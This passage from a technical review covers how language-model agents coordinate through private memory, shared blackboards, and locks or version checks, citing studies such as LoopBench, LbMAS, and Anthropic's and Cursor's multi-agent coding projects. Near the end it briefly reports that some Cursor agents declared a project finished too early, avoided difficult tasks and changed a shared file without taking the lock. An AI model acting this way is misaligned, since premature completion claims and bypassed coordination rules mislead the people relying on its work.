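Capacity barely changes between 25 and 27 messages, so it can't explain the drop. But the messages grow from two symbols to three, and in the wider set of single runs, three-symbol messages generally did worse than two-symbol ones at similar capacities. Longer messages may be harder to agree on because the agents have more positions to coordinate.

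The paper's abstract claim that memory design matters more than channel capacity seems too strong. Changing the channel shifted the notebook's accuracy by up to 0.325, while the largest gap between the notebook and plain history in the repeated settings was 0.18. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that capacity alone doesn't predict how well a pair will do. Even the notebook's lead with 25 messages is uncertain, because with three runs per condition, a permutation test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.1, however far apart the scores are.

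### Would a longer history do the same job?

With 64 messages, agents given plain history scored no better when they saw 40 past rounds instead of 20. Talebirad and colleagues varied the number of past rounds to test whether 20 were too few to learn so many codes. Agents with plain history scored 0.50 with 5 rounds, 0.34 with 10, and 0.52 with both 20 and 40. A pair with notebooks scored 0.94 with only ten rounds of history.

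With 25 messages, history length did matter. The score with plain history rose from 0.46 with five rounds to 0.80 with 20, and the score with the notebook rose from 0.64 to 0.88. At 40 rounds, they fell to 0.70 and 0.80. The researchers conclude that at high capacity the agents lack consolidation, not history. The scores fit that conclusion, but each comes from a single run, and the 0.94 result is well above the notebook's three-run average of 0.760 for the same channel.

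### Convention drift

A private notebook lets an agent coordinate with itself over time. *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical note, argues that an individual can have conventions, which are arbitrary patterns of behaviour that coordinate past and future selves. Similarly, the sender in round 180 needs to use the same code it used in round 40, even though its messages from that round are no longer in its prompt.

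Talebirad and colleagues read the senders' notebooks and found that the sender often reassigns an established message to a different object, which they call convention drift. The receiver's notes then become wrong, even if it recorded the old meaning perfectly. They suggest this is why performance with the notebook fell late in the 27-message game. The sender's input stayed at around 780 tokens, so the prompts weren't overflowing. Telling the sender to treat established meanings as fixed might help, but they haven't tried it.

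The sender usually seems to be the weaker partner. Most senders ended up with six or fewer distinct messages for the eight objects, and receivers decoded these almost as well as possible. In one of the better runs, with 25 messages, the sender's notebook defined A as red, C as blue, D as circle, E as square and B as small. It also included a rule to give colour and shape first and size only if needed. The receiver never wrote down this system, only a list of whole messages, but the pair still scored 0.88.

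Other experiments have found similar reuse of labels. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), pairs of models used unique labels 62% of the time on average, compared with 84% for pairs of people. The models' success also stopped rising after the first round. *Searching for Structure* (2024) found that artificial languages became more regular as models used them and passed them on to later generations. Talebirad and colleagues saw little increase in regularity within single runs.

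The experiments used one model, fixed roles and eight objects, and most settings had only one to three runs. The differences between designs may not hold for other models.

### When the code is in the instructions

A stronger test is to let two agents develop a code, remove their recent history and check whether they can still use the code. Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, did this with two different models, GLM-5 as the sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the receiver. A third model, Claude Opus 4.8, periodically rewrote each agent's instructions after reading that agent's scored rounds, but was never given both agents' rounds together.

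Each object was a string of four letters from an alphabet of eight, giving 8⁴ = 4,096 objects. Each message had 12 positions with two possible symbols at each, giving 2¹² = 4,096 messages, again exactly enough for each object to have its own. The receiver chose from eight candidates. On objects the agents had never played with, the pair's accuracy was 0.892 with the last 19 rounds in each prompt and 0.906 without them. A receiver that noticed only repeated letters, without knowing the code, would have scored 0.589.

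So the rewritten instructions were enough to maintain the code, but history still mattered while the pair was learning. Agents with rewritten instructions but no history in their prompts reached only 0.451, and agents with history but no rewriting reached 0.246.

This success is surprising given the trouble Talebirad and colleagues had with eight messages for eight objects. The pair probably succeeded because they used a rule that gave each letter its own block of three symbols. Once the eight blocks differed, all 4,096 messages did too. A shortage of spare messages is a bigger problem for a pair that names its objects one by one.

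Anand and colleagues also tried a harder game, with 216 objects and 256 messages, in which the messages were too short to give each letter its own block. The sender had to read the object as a number in base 6 and write that number in binary. With the original set-up, the best accuracy was 0.112, compared with 0.050 for random guessing among the 20 candidates.

One reason was that the receiver's 19 remembered rounds included an average of only 1.17 correct guesses, too few to work out the rule. The researchers changed its memory to discard failures before successes. In one comparison, this raised the number of successes in memory from 1.6 to 13.2 and accuracy from 0.091 to 0.145. When they gave the receiver the sender's rule, its accuracy rose from 0.060 to 0.968, which showed that it could use the code but had been unable to work it out.

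Further changes produced full success in only some runs. When Opus 4.8 rewrote the receiver's instructions, one run in ten learned the whole rule, compared with all four runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Naming conventions in larger groups

Private memory can also support a convention across a population. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied groups of 24 agents, all running the same model. At each step, the program paired two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five interactions, and the prompt didn't mention a wider group.

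Three of the four models tested settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round of play across the group. In a version with two letters, Llama 3.1 repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a failure. Agents could do this only because their prompts included the last result.

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) asked their model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, for a letter 2,000 times with no history, and its choices were spread almost evenly over the ten options. Two agents choosing this way would match about one time in ten. With memory, the study's agents matched in at least 85% of late interactions in every condition, so the histories must account for most of the agreement. Neither this study nor the one by Ashery and colleagues ran a group without memory.

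A longer memory made agreement worse. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 16 agents in fixed networks, where each could interact with three neighbours, and had them remember 2, 5 or 10 interactions. Over 432 runs, they found:

- In networks with short paths between agents, the final rate of matching was 99.6% with two remembered interactions and 85.2% with ten.
- In networks with tight local clusters, it fell less, from 94.2% to 89.1%.
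- More rival letters survived in both kinds of network when memories were longer.

With a longer memory window, an agent still sees its neighbours' old choices after they have switched to new ones. In the clustered networks, groups with longer memory settled faster, in about 190 rounds instead of 926, but different clusters settled on different letters.

Memory also influences which convention a population adopts. Ashery and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 two histories that were identical except that the letters Q and M were swapped. It chose M 84.8% of the time after one, but Q only 45.1% of the time after the other. Asymmetries like this can lead a whole population to settle on M, even though agents with no history showed no preference. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) models the two-word game by treating every possible history as a separate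 state, so an agent that remembers up to five interactions has (4⁶ − 1)/3 = 1,365 possible states.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) reports that follow-up work on group size found a threshold above which every population that reaches agreement chooses the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Above it, the outcome is no longer arbitrary in Lewis's sense.

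Anagnou and Salge also object that agents were prompted to maximise points and earned points for matching. The naming game therefore shows that models can sustain a convention when given a reason to, but not that they would form one unprompted. The same objection applies to the signalling game of Talebirad and colleagues, where agents are explicitly prompted to use consistent codes.

### LoopBench and symmetry breaking

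Agents sometimes need to agree on which of them should do something different. Suppose A and B both notice that they are checking supplier 20, and both move on to supplier 21. They are still checking the same supplier, and this will continue as long as they both follow the same rule. To avoid this, one must act differently from the other, which computer scientists call symmetry breaking.

In *LoopBench*, Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) tested this with agents in rings of 3, 5 or 11. Each agent chooses one of two colours and tries to differ from its two neighbours. The best possible result in an odd-sized ring is one conflict, a pair of neighbours with the same colour. If three agents all start red and all switch to blue, they still have three conflicts, and they can keep switching together forever unless one of them waits.

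The agents can't send messages. Each prompt shows an agent its own past colours and conflicts, along with its neighbours' past colours. The agent chooses a colour and writes a private note about its strategy, which the program puts into its next prompt. Every run lasted 15 steps, and the researchers repeated each setting five times.

Their main score, proximity to optimal, compares the average number of conflicts with the starting number:

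proximity = 100 × (1 − average of (conflicts − 1) / (starting conflicts − 1))

A score of 100 means the ring had only one conflict throughout, and 0 means no improvement on average. Soft Colorer is a simple algorithm in which each agent updates its colour with 30% probability at each step.

| Agent | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.5 | 57.5 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.2 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
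| Soft Colorer | 75.0 | 80.0 | 83.2 |
| Random colours | 68.8 | 54.4 | 50.0 |

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did far better than GPT-4.1 Nano, but Soft Colorer beat it on every ring, and choosing colours at random came close on the two smaller ones. The clearer advantage of o3 was that it stopped changing once it had found a good arrangement. Conflicts rose in at most 1.3% of its steps, compared with 7% to 11% for Soft Colorer. (This measure needs care too. GPT-4.1 Nano matched o3 on the ring of three, because agents that all switch together never make things worse.)

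The notes from o3 show a plausible route to the solution. They begin with a rule to avoid the neighbours' colours and later add a rule to wait one turn before switching. But Parsaee and colleagues report no condition without notes, and every prompt included the full colour history, from which a reasoning model might have worked out the same strategy afresh at each step. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of memory. *From Signals to Structure* cites LoopBench, with which it shares three authors, as showing that agents escape deadlock only when their memory structures support it, but the published comparisons don't establish that.

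In a small follow-up, the researchers put the final notes from a successful o3 run in the starting prompts of agents running o3-mini, a smaller model that had always failed on the ring of three. With o3's notes, it escaped the loop in two of three trials. o3-mini had already been keeping its own notes, so the content of the notes probably mattered more than having them. But the researchers didn't test an unrelated note or a line of ordinary advice about waiting.

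Ordinary advice might well have worked. In *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents parts of standard algorithms for graph colouring and two similar problems. Agents consistently did better with partial pseudocode than with a plain description of the task, though those running Qwen models hardly responded to it. In LoopBench, agents were told to write their notes in a style like pseudocode, so o3-mini received similar guidance.

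### Supporting a code or carrying information

In the signalling game, these roles differ in whether the receiver's memory contains anything about the current target that isn't in the message. In the designs with private memory it can't, because the receiver wrote its notes before the program chose the target. The notes support the code, but only the message carries information about the target. The same is true of the private instructions that Anand and colleagues' agents used, which are the best evidence here that stored text can sustain a convention by itself. In the naming game, an agent's history helps it predict its partner's letter but doesn't reveal the partner's current choice.

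Both agents read the public table, but the program writes it using only the results of earlier rounds, so neither agent can use it to tell the other about the current target. The table is shared state that supports a convention, and the high score with it doesn't show that agents can communicate through a store.

Memory did carry information between agents when the receiver got the sender's base-6 rule and when o3-mini got o3's notes. In both cases, one agent's text gave another a code or strategy that it had failed to work out for itself, but no information about the current round. The researchers copied the text between agents, so neither test shows whether an agent would have written the useful part down for a partner, or whether the partner would have looked for it.

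## Shared workspaces where agents post and read results

In the signalling games, the receiver could learn about the current target only from the sender's message. With a shared store, agents can also learn from what others have posted. Decades before language models, computer scientists built programs around such stores, which they called blackboards. A blackboard system also needs contributors that read and change the store. Finally, it needs a rule that decides which contributor acts next, and most of the difficulty is in that rule.

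### Hearsay-II and the control problem

*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a program that answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. The program had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and interpreted 90% of its test sentences correctly.

Speech is ambiguous at every level. A listener who can't distinguish "till" from "tell" or "brings" from "rings" already has four possible versions of "tell Bob rings". Choosing between them takes knowledge of sounds, vocabulary and grammar, and the speech-recognition system Hearsay-II kept each kind in a separate program called a knowledge source. Each knowledge source had a condition, which specified when it could help, and an action. Knowledge sources posted hypotheses on a shared blackboard and never called one another. Each hypothesis had a label such as "the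 word FLYING", its position in the recording and a credibility rating.

Here is roughly how the program handled the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?":

1. One knowledge source divides the recording into short segments of sound and posts them.
2. A monitor program detects the change and queues any knowledge source that might respond to it. One of these turns the segments into possible syllables.
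3. The syllables trigger another knowledge source, which looks up words that contain them. It typically posts about 50 candidate words for each syllable position.
4. Others join words into sequences, check the grammar, predict neighbouring words and compare those predictions with the sound.
5. A knowledge source called STOP ends the run when it finds a complete sentence with a high enough rating, or when the program has used up its resources.

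By step 4, many more actions were possible than the computer could run. A scheduler therefore estimated how useful each waiting action would be and ran the one with the highest priority. Its estimate took into account the hypotheses that had triggered the action, the changes the action would probably make, and how good the existing hypotheses about that part of the sentence were.

In *A Blackboard Architecture for Control* (1985), Barbara Hayes-Roth treated choosing a system's next action as a problem in its own right, which she called the control problem. Her design separates knowledge about the task from knowledge about what to do next. Johnson and Hayes-Roth used this design in *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (1987) to combine several ways of choosing actions, including following a plan, working backwards from a goal and taking opportunities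 as they arose.

### Linda's tuple space

Linda, a programming language from the same period, has a shared store but no scheduler. Gelernter (1985), in *Generative Communication in Linda*, calls the store tuple space. A tuple is an ordered list that starts with a name, such as (price, 31, 3.85). Programs have three operations:

- *out* adds a tuple.
- *read* finds a tuple that matches a pattern and copies its values.
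- *in* does the same, but also removes the tuple.

A pattern can have gaps. Agent A could ask for (price, 31, ?) to get supplier 31's price, or (price, ?, ?) to get a price from any supplier. If several tuples match, Linda returns one of them, and the language doesn't specify which. If none matches, A waits until another program adds one. Who acts next therefore depends on which programs have the data they asked for. If two programs try to remove the same tuple, only one gets it, so programs can also use tuples to claim tasks.

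A program that posts a tuple doesn't need to know who will read it and can finish its work before the reader starts, which direct messages don't allow. Engineers at the Space Telescope Science Institute had a controller program that needed to know where to send every message. If a recipient crashed, control of the whole system entered "an ambiguous state". The engineers considered using a blackboard to separate the programs.

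### One run of LbMAS

In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, Han and Zhang (2025) replaced the knowledge sources of a blackboard architecture with language-model agents. Their system, LbMAS, has a public area that all agents can read and private areas where a few of them can discuss a disagreement. The agents communicate only through the board and have no memory of their own. A control unit, which is also a language model, chooses which agents act.

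Suppose the question is whether 1,000 brackets cost less from supplier 7, at €4.12 each with free delivery, or from supplier 12, at €3.95 each plus €180 for delivery. An invented run might go like this:

1. A model writes prompts for some experts suited to the question, here a buyer and an accountant. They join five permanent agents: a planner, a critic, a conflict-resolver, a cleaner and a decider. The program randomly assigns each agent one of two models, Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen 2.5 72B.
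2. The control unit reads the question, the board and the agents' descriptions. It picks the planner, the buyer and the accountant.
3. Each of them receives the whole public area in its prompt and adds a message. The planner proposes comparing totals. The buyer posts €4,120 for supplier 7 and €3,950 for supplier 12, forgetting delivery. The accountant posts €4,120 and €4,130.
4. In the next round, the control unit picks the conflict-resolver, which names the buyer and the accountant. They discuss delivery in a private area, and each then posts a new message in the public one.
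5. In the third round, the control unit picks the cleaner, which deletes the buyer's old totals, and the decider, which judges that the board now contains enough to answer. It replies "supplier 7", and the run ends.

If the decider hasn't answered after four rounds, the program asks every agent for an answer and chooses the one most similar to the rest. For each answer aᵢ it calculates

V(aᵢ) = Σ sim(aᵢ, aⱼ)

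where the sum runs over all the other answers, and it picks the answer with the highest V.

Han and Zhang tested LbMAS on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. It averaged 81.7%, compared with 80.6% for ChatEval, in which agents debate, and 80.1% for a single Qwen model prompted to reason step by step. LbMAS therefore led Qwen by 1.6 points. Han and Zhang report a lead of 4.33 points over step-by-step reasoning, but they compare LbMAS with the average of Qwen and the weaker Llama.

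They measured token costs on MATH, a set of competition problems from which they used 500. GPTSwarm, AFlow and MaAS search for a good way to organise the team before they answer any questions, so their totals include training:

| System | MATH score | Training tokens (millions) | Answering tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPersona | 65.8% | – | 2.2 |
| ChatEval | 70.2% | – | 5.5 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 60.4% | – | 8.3 |
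| GPTSwarm | 67.3% | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| AFlow | 69.3% | 14.6 | 2.1 |
| MaAS | 70.8% | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| LbMAS | 72.6% | – | 4.7 |

LbMAS has the best score and the second-lowest token total. But after training, AFlow uses less than half as many tokens as LbMAS. If the totals cover the same 500 problems, AFlow's total, including training, would fall below that of LbMAS after roughly 2,800 questions.

The single Qwen model scored 76.4% on MATH, higher than every team in the table. The Llama agents probably lowered the teams' scores. LbMAS scored 78.6% when all its agents used Qwen and 58.4% when they all used Llama, which was below the 62.2% that a single Llama model scored with step-by-step reasoning.

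The control unit mainly reduced token use. When Han and Zhang removed it and let agents decide whether to respond, scores on three benchmarks changed by about half a point or less, but token use rose to between 2.9 and 4.5 times what it had been. Extra rounds didn't consistently help either. Runs averaged between three and four rounds even when the limit was eight.

None of these tests isolates the effect of the shared board. Han and Zhang leave a comparison between a board and separate agent memories to future work, so LbMAS's small lead could come from its roles or its choice of agents.

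### Agents that volunteer

A controller needs information about what each agent can do, which is hard to get when the agents' knowledge comes from hundreds of files that the controller has not read. In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) let agents volunteer for tasks instead. Their system must find the right files in a large collection and write a program that uses them to answer a question.

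Before the system receives any questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro groups the files by name, and the system assigns each group to a file agent. In one collection, eight file agents cover 1,556 astronomy files. Each file agent looks at samples from its group, such as column names and the first 20 rows of a table, and writes an analysis of how to use the data. A separate search agent can access the web.

A run then goes as follows:

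1. The main agent receives the question and chooses an action. It can plan, reason, run code, ask for help or submit its final program.
2. To ask for help, it posts a request that describes the data it needs, without naming a recipient.
3. Every helper reads the request and decides whether it can contribute. A file agent checks its earlier analysis. The search agent runs up to three rounds of web searches.
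4. Those that volunteer write to a separate response board, which only the main agent can read. A file agent might give file locations, code for loading them and advice on cleaning the data.
5. The main agent uses or ignores the replies and chooses its next action. The run ends when it submits a program or has taken ten actions.

In one published example, three of eight helpers replied, and together they covered all the files the question required. In another, no helper volunteered. The main agent reworded its request, failed again, and started searching the local files with its own code.

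The private response board keeps the helpers from influencing one another, but it also means they can't build on one another's findings the way Hearsay-II's knowledge sources did. This makes the system more like an open call for help than a workspace where partial answers accumulate.

Salemi and colleagues compared the system with three others. One put all the files in the model's prompt, and another retrieved the five most relevant files by embedding search. The third used the same helpers, but the main agent named the helper it wanted for each job. These are average scores over three benchmarks:

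| Model | All files in prompt | Top five files | Named helper | Blackboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 1.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.7% | 18.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 4.1% | 23.0% | 27.6% | 31.4% |

The blackboard scored highest with every model, though its largest relative gain, 57% with Qwen3-Coder, was only 2.9 percentage points. Salemi and colleagues also report that its advantage over named helpers grew with the number of files, reaching 211% on the astronomy collection. But the scores there, 17.95% for the blackboard and 8.47% for named helpers, give a gain of about 112%, and the collection has only 12 questions.

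They attribute the improvement to helpers judging for themselves whether they can contribute. Some evidence supports this, including a case where the main agent repeatedly failed to name the right helper. But posting a request also shows it to every helper, so the main agent may receive several answers instead of one. To separate the two effects, they would need a version in which the main agent sends each request directly to all the helpers.

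An agent that volunteers can also give wrong information. For one question about patients' "APP-Z scores", the search agent replied that these were calculated values and suggested proteins to derive them from, but one of the spreadsheets already contained the scores. The blackboard's published program for this question used that spreadsheet and got the right answer, while the named-helper version picked the wrong file.

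On a sample of 50 questions, the blackboard cost about 2.3 times as much as retrieving the top five files and 1.8 times as much as naming a helper. Salemi and colleagues give only these ratios, not token counts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the blackboard's average score was 19% higher than with named helpers, so it cost about 1.5 times as much per point. It took about the same time because the helpers work in parallel.

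Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ARIADNE*, object that neither of these systems has an overall planner, so a bad early choice can dominate everything that follows. Their own system writes programs for coding contests. Its board stores test cases, ideas for a strategy and notes on failed repairs, and a search procedure chooses which draft program to develop next. Each draft u gets the score

average reward of u + C · √(ln(N + 1) / n)

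where n is the number of visits to u, N is the number of visits to the draft it came from, and C sets how much the system explores. With C = 1 and N = 10, a draft with an average reward of 0.6 after eight visits scores 1.15. One with a reward of 0.4 after two visits scores 1.49, so the system will probably return to the less promising draft before giving up on it. The search stops when a program passes all the tests or the budget runs out.

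On one regional contest, ARIADNE solved 7 of 13 problems within five attempts, compared with 5 for the best alternative. The alternatives were other kinds of coding system, so this comparison doesn't show how much adding a planner to a blackboard helps.

### The cost of reading the board

A shared board reduces the number of links that a team of agents needs. Five agents that message one another directly need 10 links, one for each pair, but they need only five if each agent connects to a board instead. In general, the number of links falls from n(n − 1)/2 to n, although the agents may still have to read just as much.

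Suppose n agents each post w tokens in every round, after reading everything from earlier rounds. At the start of round k, the board holds n(k − 1) posts. The agents together therefore read n × n(k − 1) × w tokens in that round. Over r rounds, this adds up to

n²w · (0 + 1 + … + (r − 1)) = n²w · r(r − 1)/2

Here are the figures for five agents, four rounds and posts of 300 tokens:

| Round | Posts already on the board | Tokens read by all five agents |
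|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 7,500 |
| 3 | 10 | 15,000 |
| 4 | 15 | 22,500 |
| Total | | 45,000 |

The agents write only 6,000 tokens in that time. The reading would rise to 180,000 tokens with ten agents, or to 210,000 with five agents and eight rounds. Direct messages would require as much reading if every agent sent each post to all the others and kept the full conversation in its prompt.

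Agents save tokens by reading selectively. Suppose each post has a 20-token title, and from the second round onwards each agent reads all the titles but opens only two posts. Reading the titles takes 3,000 tokens and reading the posts takes 9,000, or 12,000 in total. As with private notes, the risk is that an agent may not open the post it needs.

Discounts for repeated input also reduce the cost. If the program only adds to the end of the board, most of what an agent reads in round 4 exactly repeats what it read in round 3. With a 90% discount on the repeated text, the 45,000 tokens would cost as much as 24,750 at full price. But deleting an old post, as LbMAS's cleaner does, changes the text from that point on, so the agents may lose some of the discount.

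The older systems were designed to read selectively. Hearsay-II's monitor gave each knowledge source pointers to the changes that had triggered it, and a Linda program receives only a tuple that matches its pattern. LbMAS puts the whole public area in every prompt, and input made up about 78% of its tokens on MATH. Its control unit limits this input by reducing the number of agents that read in each round. In Salemi and colleagues' system, helpers read requests but not one another's replies, so the total amount they read grows linearly with the number of helpers rather than quadratically.

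### Endless reactions and stopping rules

Some teams have no control unit and no main agent. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a "shared state" pattern in which all agents read and write one store directly. A program or person starts the work by putting a question or data in the store. Anthropic suggests this pattern for research where one agent's findings affect another's. An agent reading academic papers might come across an important scientist, and an agent studying industry could immediately look into the scientist's company. If one agent crashes, the others can continue.

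Without a coordinator, agents may investigate the same lead or work against each other. Anthropic considers it a harder problem that agents can keep reacting to one another's updates. Suppose agent B posts a price, "31: €3.85". Agent A asks whether that includes delivery, B replies that it is checking, A acknowledges this, and B responds to the acknowledgement. Each reply is reasonable, but the agents use up tokens without getting closer to an answer.

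A simple model shows why this can happen suddenly as a team grows. If each post prompts an average of m further posts, and m is below 1, one post leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − m) posts, including itself. That total is two when m is 0.5 and ten when m is 0.9, and it has no limit when m is 1 or above. If each agent responds to 30% of the others' posts, m is 0.6 in a team of three and 1.2 in a team of five.

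Locks and version checks can prevent agents from overwriting each other's work, but they don't stop this kind of loop, because every write is valid. Anthropic recommends building in a stopping condition from the start, and gives three options:

- a time budget
- a rule that work ends after a set number of cycles with no new findings
- an agent whose job is to decide when the store contains a good enough answer

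A time budget always ends the work, but it may cut off an agent that is about to finish. Stopping when there are no new findings depends on what counts as a finding. If any new text counts, the exchange about delivery would go on forever, so a developer should count only things like a new or corrected price. A deciding agent can judge the answer itself, but it can also stop too early or never accept an answer. Hearsay-II and LbMAS both combined a judgement of quality with a hard limit, which seems the safest choice. ARIADNE can use tests to judge quality, but most research tasks don't have such tests.

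Anthropic doesn't report how often these loops occur. For most uses, it recommends starting with a lead agent that delegates tasks and switching to another pattern only if that one causes problems.

### A blackboard by accident

Agents can also start using a shared store as a blackboard without anyone planning it. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes an exercise at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, where ten engineers in Barcelona used coding agents to build a system that helps an airline recover from disruptions, such as a broken plane or a sick crew member. All the agents worked in one code repository, kept their plans there, and followed the same numbered specification.

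So many agents were changing the code that they caused problems for automated builds. The engineers therefore told the agents to continually commit their changes and merge them with the main version. As a side effect, whenever an agent updated its plan, the others soon received the update along with the code.

One agent was writing a component that searched for ways to recover from a disruption. That component depended on another agent's code, which checked whether a proposed recovery was valid. When one agent marked a line of a plan as in progress, the other left it alone. Once the work was done, the other agent could see that it was free to continue and could read notes on how the first had done it. The engineers then began to use this form of coordination deliberately, for example by telling an agent to watch the repository for a cost model and integrate it when it arrived.

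The frequent updates overloaded the system that tested every change, so the engineers told the agents to share their work only in larger, more complete pieces. That reduced the load on the testing system but also ended the steady progress reports. Edwards-Alexander recommends keeping messages separate from the code so the agents can report progress without triggering tests. He also doubts he could reliably get agents to coordinate this way again, even though the team traced the behaviour to a single prompt.

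## Claiming tasks and avoiding conflicting writes

The Thoughtworks agents avoided duplicate work because one marked a line of the plan as in progress before the other looked at it. If both had looked before either marked the line, both would have started the same task. The same problem can occur with any shared file when two agents read it and then both change it.

### A lost update

Suppose agents A and B keep supplier prices in one shared table, and each saves the whole table when it makes a change. Version 7 lists supplier 12's price as €3.95.

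1. A and B both open version 7.
2. A finds that supplier 12 has cut its price to €3.80. It changes that line and saves the table as version 8.
3. B finds supplier 31 at €3.85. It adds that line to its own copy, which it made from version 7, and saves the table as version 9.

Version 9 has B's new line, but it lists supplier 12 at €3.95 again. This is called a lost update. Neither agent misread anything and neither save produced an error, but the company will order from supplier 31 and pay €50 too much for its 1,000 brackets.

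Any store that keeps only the latest save can lose updates when several agents write at once. *S-Bus* (2026) tested four agents writing to one shared entry at the same time and found silent overwrites in all 20 trials.

If B had added only its own line to the table, both A's price and B's change would have survived. But smaller writes wouldn't help if both agents changed the same line, or if both wrote their names next to the same free task.

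With a lock, an agent has to reserve the table before reading it:

1. A takes the lock and opens version 7.
2. B asks for the lock and has to wait.
3. A saves version 8 and releases the lock.
4. B takes the lock, opens version 8, adds supplier 31 and saves version 9.

With optimistic concurrency, both agents can read whenever they like, but each save has to give the version it started from:

1. A and B both open version 7.
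2. A saves its change and gives version 7 as its starting point. The table is still at version 7, so the store accepts the change and moves to version 8.
3. B tries to save its change, also starting from version 7. The store rejects it.
4. B opens version 8, adds supplier 31 and saves version 9.

Both methods produce the right table. A lock makes B wait even if A ends up changing nothing, whereas optimistic concurrency lets B proceed without waiting and repeat some work only if there is a conflict. For optimistic concurrency to work, the store must compare the version numbers and save the change in one indivisible step. Otherwise A could save between B's check and B's save, and B would overwrite A's update.

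### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes a project at Anthropic that used locks on a large scale. Carlini had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Each agent had its own copy of the code in a separate container, and a central git repository held the shared version. Git tracks changes to files and merges them.

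No agent was in charge. Each one went through the same cycle:

1. It chose a task and claimed it by adding a text file to a shared folder, such as "parse_if_statement.txt".
2. If another agent had just claimed the same task, git refused the duplicate and the agent had to pick something else.
3. It did the work, fetched the other agents' changes and merged them with its own. It then sent the result to the central repository and removed its text file.
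4. A simple loop started a new session in a fresh container.

Each text file was a lock on one task. The agents used a kind of optimistic concurrency to acquire these locks, since git normally accepts an update only if it builds on the latest shared version.

To help each new session pick up the work, Carlini told the agents to keep detailed progress files and update them often. An agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. A bigger problem appeared near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini added automatic tests and stricter rules to prevent this.

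After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites and could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three processor families. It still relied on GCC, an established compiler, for a small part of the start-up code on one of those families. The code it produced was also less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.

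### How the Linux kernel stalled the team

At first, each agent could work on a different failing test from the test suites, and later each could try to compile a different small program. But compiling the Linux kernel was one enormous task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and then overwrote the other agents' fixes. Having 16 agents didn't help.

Carlini doesn't explain why the lock files failed to prevent this. But even perfect locks would have left 15 agents with nothing to do while one fixed the only visible bug.

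The solution was to use GCC to divide up the kernel. A new test program compiled a random selection of files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC, which Carlini could trust. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it didn't, the test program could switch some of those files to GCC and try again to narrow down the fault.

Suppose a kernel has 1,000 files and one agent tests the new compiler on 50 of them. If the test fails because of a single file, the agent can find that file in about six rounds by halving the list each time. Another agent with a different 50 files will probably find a different bug, so both can make progress.

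This method can miss bugs that appear only when the new compiler handles two particular files together. With these invented numbers, a test would include both files about once in 400 tries. Carlini found pairs of files that worked separately but failed together, and needed another debugging technique to identify them.

### Twenty agents and one file

Cursor, which makes a code editor, had much less success with a lock. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Lin described a team of agents with equal status that coordinated through a single file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, and a lock was supposed to keep two agents from taking the same task. Twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three, and spent most of their time waiting. Lin's later report, *Towards self-driving codebases*, says the twenty did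 the work of one to three agents.

The agents were also bad at using the lock. Some kept it too long or failed to release it, and others tried to take a lock they already held. Sometimes an agent changed the file without taking the lock. Lin found that more prompting didn't help.

Cursor then switched to optimistic concurrency, so a write failed if the state had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, because an agent could no longer block the others by forgetting to release a lock. Lin gives no throughput figure for this version. The agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the project as a whole.

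The next versions gave agents different roles. In one, a planner wrote a plan, an executor handed out the work and a judge decided whether to continue, but everything had to wait for the slowest worker. In another, the executor also did the planning, and it had so many jobs that it sometimes failed to start new workers or declared the project finished too early.

In the final design, a main planner divides up the project and can pass large parts of it to subplanners. Each worker takes one task and completes it in its own copy of the repository, without communicating with other workers. It then reports its work and any problems or findings to the planner that requested the task. The workers therefore don't need a shared coordination file. During a week-long run to build a web browser, this system peaked at about 1,000 commits per hour.

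Two other bottlenecks resembled the lock. An integrator agent was meant to check quality and reduce conflicts when workers merged their changes, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Cursor removed it. Cursor had also required every commit to be completely correct. A single typo could halt the whole team, and many agents would try to fix it and interfere with one another, much as Carlini's agents did on the Linux kernel. Lin found it better to accept a small, steady number of errors and fix them in a final pass before release.

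### How a lock limits a team

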